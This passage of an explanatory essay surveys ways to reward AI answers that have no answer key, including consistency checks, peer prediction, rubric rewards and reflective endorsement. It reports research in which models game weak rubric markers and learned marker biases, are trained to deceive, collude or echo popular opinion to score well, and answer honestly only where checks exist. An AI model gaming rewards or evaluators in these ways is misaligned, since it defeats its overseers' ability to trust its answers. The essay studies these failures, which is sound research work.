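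Voting also requires answers that can match. Two mathematical solutions can both end in 42, but two reports comparing research plans won't be identical, so a developer would have to count only which plan each report chose and ignore the reasoning. Question 5 can be phrased as yes or no, but voting on it would reinforce whichever view the oracle already gave more often, much as letting the oracle reward its own moral arguments would.

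### Contradictions reveal errors

Consistency across different questions is a stricter test than repetition, because logic determines how the answers must fit together. Suppose an oracle gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 55% chance that it won't. At least one of these must be wrong, and this is clear before the vote. A bettor could profit by selling the oracle two tickets at prices that match its probabilities. One costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the bill passes, and the other costs 55 cents and pays a dollar if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.15 and pays out $1 either way.

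A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses the idea to test whether stock market forecasts are coherent, without using any outcomes. Forecasts with more complicated logical connections were less coherent, even from models that did well on simpler ones.

These checks also apply to events decades away. If an oracle gives a sea wall a 40% chance of failing by 2060 and a 35% chance of failing by 2070, it has made a mistake, because any failure by 2060 is also a failure by 2070.

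The same reasoning can find errors in systems that are far better than people. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess program much stronger than any human player. Leela gives each position a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Few people could tell whether a particular value is right, but even a beginner can see that some pairs of positions should have equal values. For example, the value should stay the same when a player makes their only legal move.

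| Positions that should have equal values | Values differ by more than 0.05 | Values differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A board without pawns, before and after rotating or reflecting it | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the move Leela recommends | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Before and after swapping the two players' positions | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |

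Large differences were rare, but 0.09% of the 200,000 boards in the first row is still about 180 cases. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

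Fluri and colleagues found similar errors in language models of the time. GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse from one year to the next, which is impossible for a record. When they asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions, it was sometimes more willing to release a suspect who had committed more crimes.

### Coherent answers can all be wrong

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Consistency is only weak evidence that the answers are right. A program that gave every chess position a value of 0 would pass every check in the table and be useless for choosing a move. An oracle that mistook a carefully plotted novel for history could answer thousands of questions about it without contradicting itself.

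Consistency is risky as the only reward. If an oracle gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 55% chance of failing, it could satisfy a consistency check by changing the forecasts to 60% and 40%, or to 10% and 90%. The check would score both pairs equally, although they disagree about whether the bill is likely to pass.

Making the smallest correction is safer. The two forecasts add up to 15 points too much, so the oracle takes 7.5 points off each, leaving 52.5% and 47.5%. If the bill passes, the total squared error of the two forecasts falls from 0.4625 to 0.45125. If it fails, the error falls from 0.5625 to 0.55125. The improvement is about 0.011 either way, which is the sum of the squares of the two corrections. *Dutch Books for Language Models* describes earlier research that also found guaranteed improvements of this kind, on average across events. But most of the error remains, because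 it comes from not knowing whether the bill will pass, and the contradiction contains no information about that.

Making an oracle's answers agree can reduce the number it gets right, even when it lowers the total squared error. Suppose an oracle gives a true statement a 70% chance of being true, but gives a reworded version only 20%. If anything above 50% counts as "true", one of its two answers is right. Averaging them gives 45% for both, which lowers the total squared error but makes both answers wrong. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports mixed results from forcing a language model's probabilities to be coherent without further training. Accuracy on statements and their negations rose from 52.7% to 61.2%, but accuracy on pairs of paraphrases fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. A version of the model trained to avoid incoherent bets was more accurate than its control.

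Training for accuracy doesn't reliably make a system coherent either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a model on the outcomes of real events, then measured how easily a bettor could exploit contradictions in its forecasts. The contradictions shrank by 15% overall and by 75% for forecasts that two events would both happen, but they grew by 46% between forecasts of an event and its negation.

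Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might also catch lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. A liar does have to remember more as the number of questions grows. But the human simulator from the diamond example can easily stay consistent, because the beliefs it imitates may be perfectly consistent. It could answer that the diamond is in place, that nobody has entered and that the case isn't empty, even after a thief has taken the diamond.

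### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Both kinds of self-consistency can favour a popular mistake. For example, a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3 turns 4 times, because travelling around the large circle adds an extra turn. Most groups of people would vote for 3, the obvious answer, because the large circle's circumference is three times as long. This problem appeared in the SAT, an American college entrance test, in 1982, and even the person who set it got it wrong.

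Peer prediction instead measures how well people predict each other's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models. In an example from Qiu and colleagues' slides about that work, Alice knows that the answer to a geometry problem about circles is 4, while Bob thinks it is 3. Alice sees the mistake that leads to 3 and predicts that Bob will make it. Bob doesn't see it, so he predicts that Alice will also answer 3. A judge who knows no geometry can see that Alice's prediction was right and Bob's was wrong, which suggests that Alice understands the problem better.

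Alice could cheat by predicting Bob's answer honestly and giving a random answer of her own. Qiu and colleagues therefore stop asking for predictions and give the job to a third party, Carol. She estimates how likely Bob is to give each answer, reads Alice's answer and then revises her estimate. Alice's score is

score = ln(Carol's probability for Bob's actual answer after reading Alice's) − ln(her probability for it before)

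Alice earns a positive score if her answer makes Bob's less surprising to Carol.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob separately study whether a compound slows a disease. Each is right 80% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If Alice reports "yes", Carol should raise her probability that Bob will also say "yes" from 50% to 68%. Alice scores ln(0.68 ÷ 0.5), or 0.31, if Bob agrees with her and ln(0.32 ÷ 0.5), or −0.45, if he doesn't. The table shows her average score if Bob is honest and Carol assumes Alice is too.

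| What Alice reports | Average score |
|---|---|
| Her own conclusion | +0.07 |
| A random answer | −0.07 |
| The opposite of her conclusion | −0.21 |

Alice does best by telling the truth as she sees it, even though nobody has tested the compound.

### Restoring truthfulness with a much smaller model

Language models play all the roles in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. The paper calls Carol's role the expert, although the expert may be much less knowledgeable than the models it helps score.

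The researchers first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it with peer prediction. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions in 85 subjects. The expert was an untrained copy of SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the damaged model to prefer the former.

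This restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than asking SmolLM, or even a 7-billion-parameter model, to judge the answers directly. The researchers used correct answers only to measure the results.

The experiment shows that a very weak model can help separate honest answers from deliberately deceptive ones, but not that peer prediction can make a model more truthful than it originally was. The model had known many of the answers before the researchers trained it to deceive, and peer-prediction training had little effect on an ordinary Llama.

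In another test, peer prediction worked better with a small expert than with a large one. The table shows the correlation between the scores and whether each answer was correct, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. The models answering the questions had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the expert or judge, in billions of parameters | Peer prediction | Judging the answers directly |
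|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A well-informed juror can often work out the answer without a witness, but an ignorant juror depends on one, so honest testimony helps a lot and a lie does a lot of harm. The correlations are low partly because the test compares a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label, but that doesn't explain why the largest experts gave wrong answers higher scores. A developer would have to find an expert that is weak enough but not too weak. The researchers suggest trying several on questions with known answers, which again requires a small answer key.

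Peer prediction also worked much better in some subjects than in others. Across topics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Mathematics is also one of the subjects where an oracle needs peer prediction least, because it already has proof checkers and answer keys.

### When everyone changes their answers in the same way

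Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by being the only one to lie, and that no other equilibrium gives higher rewards. The proof assumes that everyone, including the expert, starts with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. They call this assumption unrealistic and prove a weaker result without it. If the group of participants and experts is large enough and has a representative range of beliefs, and those beliefs don't differ too much, nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying alone.

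However, another equilibrium can score as high as honesty. Suppose Alice and Bob both report the opposite of what they found about the compound. They still agree 68% of the time, so each still scores 0.07 on average. Neither can gain by returning to the truth alone, because an honest Alice would usually disagree with Bob's reversed answers. The score depends only on how their answers relate to each other, and that relationship stays the same when both swap "yes" and "no".

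Alice and Bob could also both answer "yes" every time. Carol would soon learn to expect this, and Alice's answer would then give her no new information and score 0. But that protection works only if Carol learns how they behave. If she kept giving each of Bob's possible answers a 50% chance, Alice and Bob would score 0.31 every time, more than four times their reward for honesty.

Qiu and colleagues' proof deals with one participant deceiving alone. They leave collusion as an open problem, but they did test groups of four with one, two or three deceptive members. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones when at least half the group was deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored better, but the results were mixed when three of the four members were deceptive.

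The participants don't need to plan any of this. If they are copies of one model, a single training update changes all of them in the same way.

Participants can coordinate even better by reporting popular beliefs. The proof covers participants who disguise their own conclusions, but a participant could ignore its conclusion and report what most people would say. Suppose Alice and Bob agree 95% of the time about what most people would say, and the popular answer is "yes" on half the questions. If Carol learns how often they agree, each earns an average of 0.49, about seven times the reward for honesty. This is the human simulator again, rewarded here even though no human judge is involved. Checking a few answers might expose the strategy, but the scores alone would not.

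An oracle also earns no reward for revealing something only it knows. Suppose it alone has discovered that the compound breaks down in the liver. None of the other answers reflect this, so revealing it doesn't help Carol predict them. Qiu and colleagues propose a larger and more varied group, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one with a piece of information. In their slides, they say they are not satisfied with this as a solution to either secret knowledge or collusion. Adding equally capable oracles would make it more likely that another participant knows about the breakdown in the liver, but oracles trained in similar ways would also be more likely to share mistakes.

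## Do open-ended questions leave any usable ground truth?

Open-ended questions lack an answer key, test or scheduled outcome for different reasons, and the reason affects how much a judge's opinion is worth.

| Why there is no key | Example | What a careful human judgement provides |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is definite, but nobody can check it | Would the research plan that the funder rejected have saved more lives? | Evidence about the answer, which may be wrong |
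| The answer depends on a standard that people share | Is this explanation clear enough for a beginner? | Part of what makes the answer correct |
| People dispute whether any answer is correct | Do we have duties to people not yet born? | Evidence, a preference or both, depending on one's view of ethics |

Human opinion comes closest to ground truth when the answer depends on a shared standard. For example, an explanation is clear enough for beginners if beginners find it clear. An oracle that learned to predict people's reactions would be useless for guarding the diamond, but the question here is about those reactions. Raters can still misapply their own standard, for instance by thinking they understand an explanation when they don't.

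Question 4, which of two research plans is better, can fall into any row of the table. If the funder decides that "better" means more lives saved within twenty years, the answer is definite, but checking it would require carrying out both plans. If "better" means more interesting to other scientists, the answer depends on their shared standards. If one plan would greatly help a few very sick people and the other would slightly help many, the choice may depend on a disputed moral question. Questions of strategy, such as how a government should respond to a new technology, can also fall into any row.

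Question 5, about duties to people not yet born, belongs in the last row. An answer may still contain claims we can check, such as how long nuclear waste stays dangerous, but those claims won't settle the question.

### Marking an answer with a rubric

Developers often reward open-ended answers with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Someone, often another AI model, writes the criteria for a question and gives each a weight. The system in training answers the question, and a second AI model, the marker, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The training code turns those decisions into one number:

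reward = (weight of desirable features present + weight of undesirable features absent) ÷ total weight

Suppose a rubric for Question 4 has the four criteria below, and two answers compare the plans.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the main uncertainty in each plan | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how each plan could fail | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the costs | 3 | Yes | No |
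| Makes a false claim about either plan (undesirable) | 3 | Yes | No |

Both answers score 12 ÷ 15, or 0.8. Answer A covers everything but contains a false claim, while Answer B is accurate but leaves out the costs. Five more false claims would not lower Answer A's score, because the marker only decides whether an answer contains any.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes several sources of rubric criteria. Some developers apply the same general principles to every question, others generate a separate list for each question, and some revise the criteria as the system changes. Rubrics are attractive because people can read them and see why an answer scored well, which they can't do with a reward model that outputs a single number.

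### What a stronger marker fixes

A rubric reward can fail because the marker gives credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested for both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they used a weak marker, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in another.

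A panel of three leading models from different companies, which was not used in training, marked the same answers against the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, the weak marker agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger marker agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the marker had just started to credit. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

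| Marker used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak marker, most of the new credit was undeserved. This estimate is conservative, because credit for a criterion counted as undeserved only if no panel member approved it.

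About a third of the errors involved criteria with two requirements, where the marker accepted an answer that met only one. For example, it might credit an answer for "recommends a blood test and explains why" when the answer gave no explanation. In other cases the marker gave credit for stating something the answer only implied, or accepted any remark on the right topic. The stronger marker made about one-seventh as many errors, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions, so these look like general weaknesses of rubric marking.

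Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without consulting the panel, when training had stopped helping. They had the model write ten answers to each question with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. A model that has learned to meet the rubric should write much the same answers either way. This measure closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak marker's own reward did not show when training had stopped helping, because it kept rising until the end or very close to it.

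Markers can also have preferences that no criterion mentions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to the reward. Each answer received its ordinary rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself. In six of eight runs, the small model being trained learned to get the bonus while its ordinary score stalled or fell.

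The damage also showed up on HealthBench, a separate test made up of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. Ordinary rubric training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The model exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, it adopted particular favoured words by about step 116, but took until about step 478 to adopt self-praise, which was more common in poor answers. A bias towards a feature of good answers is probably also harder for a developer to notice, because early in training it favours the same answers as good marking.

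### When the rubric asks for the wrong things

The strong marker removed much of the false credit, but the answers still got worse in ways the rubric hardly measured. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three judges to compare the medical model trained with the strong marker against the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

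The judges also rated the answers on a seven-point scale without the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02.

No answer key shows which verdict was right, and the judges may just dislike long answers. But the trained model's answers also contained more incorrect claims, which is hard to explain as a difference in taste. The stronger marker helped here too. In a comparison across all four runs, it reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but quality still fell below where it started in both subjects.

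The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for mentioning things. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the marker to verify a claim or check that something was absent.

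Training increased the share of "include this" criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given the weights, the gain added roughly 13 points out of 100 and the loss subtracted less than 0.2. Adding a paragraph with two required facts and one mistake will therefore usually raise a system's score.

A rubric writer can list facts a good answer should mention, but can't list every false, irrelevant or overconfident thing a bad answer might contain. Even in HealthBench's rubrics, about three-quarters of the weight goes to criteria that reward including something. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric. They also trained only once in each setting.

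### Leaving out criteria at random

A simple remedy is to change the rubric slightly at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric before calculating the reward. The training code scores all the answers it compares on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair, and it draws a new selection at the next step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to look "well organised", then earns credit only some of the time.

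GPT-4o-mini marked the models' answers during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs twenty times as much to run, marked their answers to separate test questions. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria used in training | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average late in training | Science, best score | Science, average late in training |
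|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half, chosen at random | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout had little effect on the best score but reduced the decline that followed. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 in the ordinary run, and still fell 16.4 points with dropout. A developer who could stop at the peak would gain little from dropout, but finding the peak requires the expensive judge.

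Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear organisation, dropping each independently with a probability of one half removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes all three half the time, and this improved the scores further. Another method, which gives more weight to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, did worse than the plain rubric (27.0 against 28.2 in medicine), perhaps because it gives the most weight to the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

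Dropout can't add anything that the rubric lacks. If no criterion penalises false claims, no random selection of criteria will either. The stronger judge in this study also marked against rubrics, so its scores show whether answers deserved the credit they received, not whether the rubrics contained the right criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that target particular faults, or updating rubrics as the system changes. But a criterion such as "contains no false claims" only works if the marker can recognise a false claim.

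### A model that rewards its own moral arguments

A rubric for Question 5 would have to list what a good answer contains, and its author's moral views could easily shape that list. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind instead rewarded a model for arguing well, on the premise that a model that argues better will also judge better.

The researchers used an AI model to extract moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and write each one as a situation with two duties. A logic program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Without this check, the model being trained could have earned rewards by proposing an easy compromise. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed, and the researchers paired each with five ethical theories to make 780 training tasks.

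For each task, a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family wrote eight arguments from the viewpoint of one theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then judged each of the 28 pairs of arguments twice, reversing the order the second time. If it preferred a different argument when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons earned higher rewards, with a penalty for being longer than the others in the group.

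The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from outside its training.

| How often the model... | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Took the narrator's side whichever person told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
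| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but no better at judging. It wrote "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "even if" less often. It still agreed with whichever person in a quarrel told the story.

Before training, the self-judging model broadly agreed with people about which arguments were good. On arguments that people had already rated, when the model chose the same argument whichever order the two were shown in, it chose the one people preferred 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time where people had a strong preference. Such a judge can still provide a reward that fails to improve moral judgement. Training also made the model less consistent at judging other people's arguments, as the share of verdicts that flipped with the order rose from 29.9% to 38.5%.

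Consistency was also easy to get without training. With four example answers in the prompt, changing the order changed the untrained model's verdict in only 2.1% of cases, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0%.

The experiments used one small model, with one training run per setting and no separate judge, so the results might not carry over to larger systems or other judges. The tests also rest on moral assumptions. Each fable has a single official moral, and accepting a user's framing counts as a failure even when the framing might be reasonable. The moral question the model had to answer was which of two conflicting duties mattered more, but the logic program could establish only that they conflicted.

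### Does every reward come down to plausibility?

Some people think this failure is unavoidable. In an online debate about how to train AI systems to do philosophy, one participant argued that every available method in some way rewards answers for seeming right:

- Training on human philosophy teaches a system to write what people have found plausible enough to write down.
- Rewarding answers on questions where people are confident, and hoping that the skill carries over, starts from what seems obvious to people.
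- Consistency checks reward one particular kind of plausibility.
- Training in a setting where good philosophy is useful for something else might produce a capable philosopher, but nobody knows what that setting would be. The system would also still need a reason to share its conclusions.

The same participant added that people also work this way when they think through a problem, producing ideas and keeping the ones that seem good. A careful thinker is protected because the same mind produces and judges the ideas, so the judge isn't much weaker than the author. That protection disappears when a human judges an oracle's ideas.

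One objection to training on plausibility is that people have found incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on where they started. Analytic philosophy, continental philosophy and the non-Western traditions all have thoughtful defenders. A system that optimises for plausibility could end up with any of them, or with something worse. On this view, developers should train the system in some other way, have an independent reason to think it will be good at philosophy, and use plausibility only to catch mistakes.

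Keeping a measure out of training preserves some of its value, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues kept their panel out of training. But this protection weakens with repeated use. If developers check the answers, find them implausible, change the training and repeat this fifty times, they are selecting for plausibility, only more slowly than if they had trained on the measure directly.

The claim that everything reduces to plausibility is too broad for some of the questions in the first table. Parts of Question 4 are forecasts, such as whether a plan will reach its first milestone within a year, and judges can score these against what happens, regardless of how plausible they sounded. Where the answer depends on a shared standard, what seems right to informed people is close to the correct answer. The claim is strongest for Question 5 and for questions with definite answers that nobody can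 check. Some people hope that the reasoning a system learns in checkable fields will carry over to these questions, but an essay from the research group Forethought acknowledges that the right ways of reasoning may differ in fields where nobody can check the answers.

### Copying how people make progress

Evan Hubinger, who proposed market making, is more optimistic. He points out that people have repeatedly discovered truths that nobody knew before, so training might copy whatever made this possible. He compares four sources of human progress with training methods.

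| How people make progress | Closest form of training | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|---|
| They test ideas against the world | Rewards from outcomes | Very important, but gives nobody a reason to share what they find |
| They review each other's work | Rewards from a judge, including debate | Sceptical |
| They work on a problem in good faith for years and share the results | Let a model think for a long time, then train it to reach the same result faster | A big part of human progress, but hard to turn into a training procedure |
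| They bet on their beliefs | Reward forecasts, and ideas that change forecasts | Very successful for people and underexplored for AI |

His doubts about peer review come from the replication crisis, in which many published results did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Scientists had learned to produce what journals would accept. He thinks most good science comes from people who care more about the problem than the paper.

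A reader asked how these training signals would work for philosophy. Outcomes don't settle philosophical questions, which also rules out markets, since they depend on outcomes eventually arriving. Hubinger distrusts peer review. That leaves good-faith work, which requires a system that is already honest and good at philosophy. If the system has a mistaken way of reasoning, more time to think may take it further in the wrong direction, and training would then make the result permanent.

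In another reply, someone who works on AI markets for mathematics suggested that a few testable claims could keep the other rewards tied to the truth. The peer-prediction example shows how this might work. Alice and Bob earned an average of 0.07 each for honest answers about the compound, and the same if both always reported the opposite. Suppose a laboratory checks one answer in twenty and gives a bonus of 1 point if it is right. Honest answers then earn more on average, because they are right 80% of the time and gain 0.04, while reversed answers are right 20% of the time and gain only 0.01.

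The suggestion was untested when it was made, and it has limits even in theory. A bonus of this size would do little to deter participants from reporting popular opinion, which earned 0.49 in the same example. The bonus also works only if participants can't tell which answers somebody might check. An oracle can easily tell that no laboratory will ever check an answer about duties to future people, so it could answer chemistry questions honestly and give whatever answers earned the most on ethics.

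Strategy fits Hubinger's comparison better. A claim that a new law will slow an industry down implies forecasts about investment and hiring over the next two years, which people can score. The scores won't show whether the law was wise, but repeated failures would be good reason to distrust the reasoning behind the claim.

### Answers that people would endorse on reflection

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, describes much of philosophy as deciding how to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people have a fairly good sense of what counts as manipulating someone in ordinary conversation, but not of what would count when the speaker can predict exactly how the listener will react to every phrase.

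He separates the problem into capability and disposition. Capability means being good at the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to acquire it, because a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at working out how people would extend their own ideas. Disposition means using that ability when answering, which he considers the harder part. A system might be able to work out what people would conclude after careful thought, yet give an answer that follows some other way of reasoning or pleases the person asking.

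Some readers were less confident that AI systems would be capable at philosophy. One asked what would happen if the systems overtook people in most fields but lagged in philosophy, since by then it might be too late to stop. Carlsmith accepts that timing matters, because people may want earlier systems to help with philosophical questions.

His standard for a good answer is reflective endorsement, which means people would accept the answer, and the way the system reached it, if they thought it through. He deliberately chose this over "correct". On a question such as whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, he doubts there must be a single right way to extend existing moral ideas. People may still care which way a system chooses, because they want that way to be their own.

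The standard has a practical advantage for training, because what people would endorse is partly a fact about people. If a careful person read the arguments on both sides of Question 5 and discussed them for a month, their conclusion could serve as a training target even if there is no moral fact behind it. This target differs from the answers of Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, which match what people already believe.

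In practice, people can't supply this target for the hardest cases. Carlsmith gives three reasons why an AI system might not be able to ask people whether some form of influence is manipulative. The case may be too complicated for anyone to understand, there may be no time to ask, or the answer may depend on how the system explains the case. If people would say yes after one honest description and no after another, the system effectively chooses their answer by choosing the description. A training reward based on people's approval would have the same weakness.

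Philosophy also lacks a workaround available in forecasting. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050, but people can score the same forecaster's predictions for next month. Carlsmith points out that ethics has no equivalent. People can observe how moral opinion changes and where it settles, but this doesn't show whether it settled in the right place.

He does not think developers must solve all of philosophy before they build advanced AI. Many philosophical mistakes do little harm, and a system can often ask people what they want. He worries most about mistakes that are hard to reverse, such as widespread manipulation or bad decisions about how to govern space.

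### Which reflection, and whose?

Different ways of reflecting can lead the same person to different conclusions, which is a problem for reflective endorsement. Carlsmith raised this objection himself in *On the limits of idealized values*, an earlier essay about the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value.

He imagines a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her too. Whether she should be an egoist then depends on whether her ideal process of reflection includes reading the book. She would call the change brainwashing before reading it, but afterward she would say that the book opened her eyes.

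For a question of fact, an independent truth can settle which process is better. A speech that convinces someone that two plus two is five has misled them. But on the view Carlsmith examines, there is no independent truth about values, so nothing outside the process can show whether it went wrong. One possible test is to treat a method of persuasion as suspicious if it would have worked for any message. But people also come to love whichever town they grew up in, and few would call that brainwashing.

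More knowledge may not help either. *On the limits of idealized values* describes "galaxy Joe", a version of its author with a brain the size of a galaxy. He wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons he can't explain to ordinary people, and insists that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. He may have seen something important or become an alien with strange tastes. An oracle that knew far more than its judges could leave them with the same uncertainty about its answers.

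Many philosophers reflect by adjusting their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together, a method known as reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, John Rawls proposed it partly in response to the worry that people's moral judgements contain distortions. However, the method often leaves several stopping points. Consider three claims that bear on Question 5:

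1. It would be wrong to bury waste that will poison people born in 200 years, even if it harms nobody alive today.
2. We have duties only to people who already exist.
3. An act is wrong only if it breaks a duty to somebody.

The three claims can't all be true, but any two of them are consistent. A person who rejects the second will say that we have duties to people not yet born, and a person who rejects either of the others can say that we don't. A reward for consistency would score the three resulting positions equally.

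Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggested in a comment on Carlsmith's newer essay that building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy could be a philosophical mistake. He acknowledged that Carlsmith had not proposed this. But a developer who wants to train on reflective endorsement has to choose a procedure and the people who will follow it. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy a system should follow with that of whose wishes it should obey, and leaves both open.

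### What each side would accept as evidence

These disagreements lead to different tests of whether an oracle is good at philosophy or strategy.

| View | What would count in the oracle's favour | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward comes down to plausibility | A reason to trust the training that doesn't depend on how the answers sound | Philosophers finding the answers convincing, if training rewarded that |
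| Training should copy human inquiry | Successful forecasts, and ideas that others can test and build on | Approval from reviewers |
| Answers should win endorsement on reflection | Reasoning that holds up under expert review and further reflection, and that inspection of the system's internal workings supports | Knowing what people would endorse without acting on it |
| Reflection has no single endpoint | The same answer from several reasonable ways of reflecting | Endorsement after one procedure that the developer chose |

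Researchers can already try parts of this. Carlsmith recommends collecting examples of excellent human reasoning about new cases, especially cases that people faced in practice. He also suggests letting AI systems reflect on their own principles in a contained setting and studying what they conclude.

Researchers could extend that last experiment to test the objection to reflective endorsement. They could start many copies of a system from the same principles, give them Question 5, and vary the order of the arguments, their opponents and their thinking time. If half the copies concluded that we have duties to future people and half that we don't, the answer would depend on the procedure, and a reward based on any one procedure would train the system to share that procedure's bias.

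If nearly all the copies agreed, the choice of procedure would matter less, but the agreement could still come from the books and websites they all learned from. Repeating the experiment with systems trained on different philosophical traditions would be a harder test. The researchers would also have to fix the list of reasonable procedures before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could drop procedures whose conclusions they disliked.

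## Does training on checkable questions carry over to the rest?

Developers can check millions of answers about mathematics, code and recent news, but nobody can check an answer about duties to people not yet born. Developers might hope for transfer, in which an oracle trained only on checkable questions also reasons well and answers honestly on the others. They might also try anchoring, in which a learned judge scores every answer and developers keep correcting the judge with the answers they can check.

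### A weak teacher and a strong student

In 2023 Burns and colleagues tested whether a system can become better than the judge that trains it, using a small language model in place of human judges. EleutherAI, a research group that later worked on the same problem, describes the three models involved:

- The weak teacher, a small model, learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, with some mistakes.
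- The strong student, a larger model, learns only from the weak teacher's labels.
- Another copy of the larger model learns from correct labels, which shows how well the student could have done.

The result is

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (larger model with correct labels − weak teacher)

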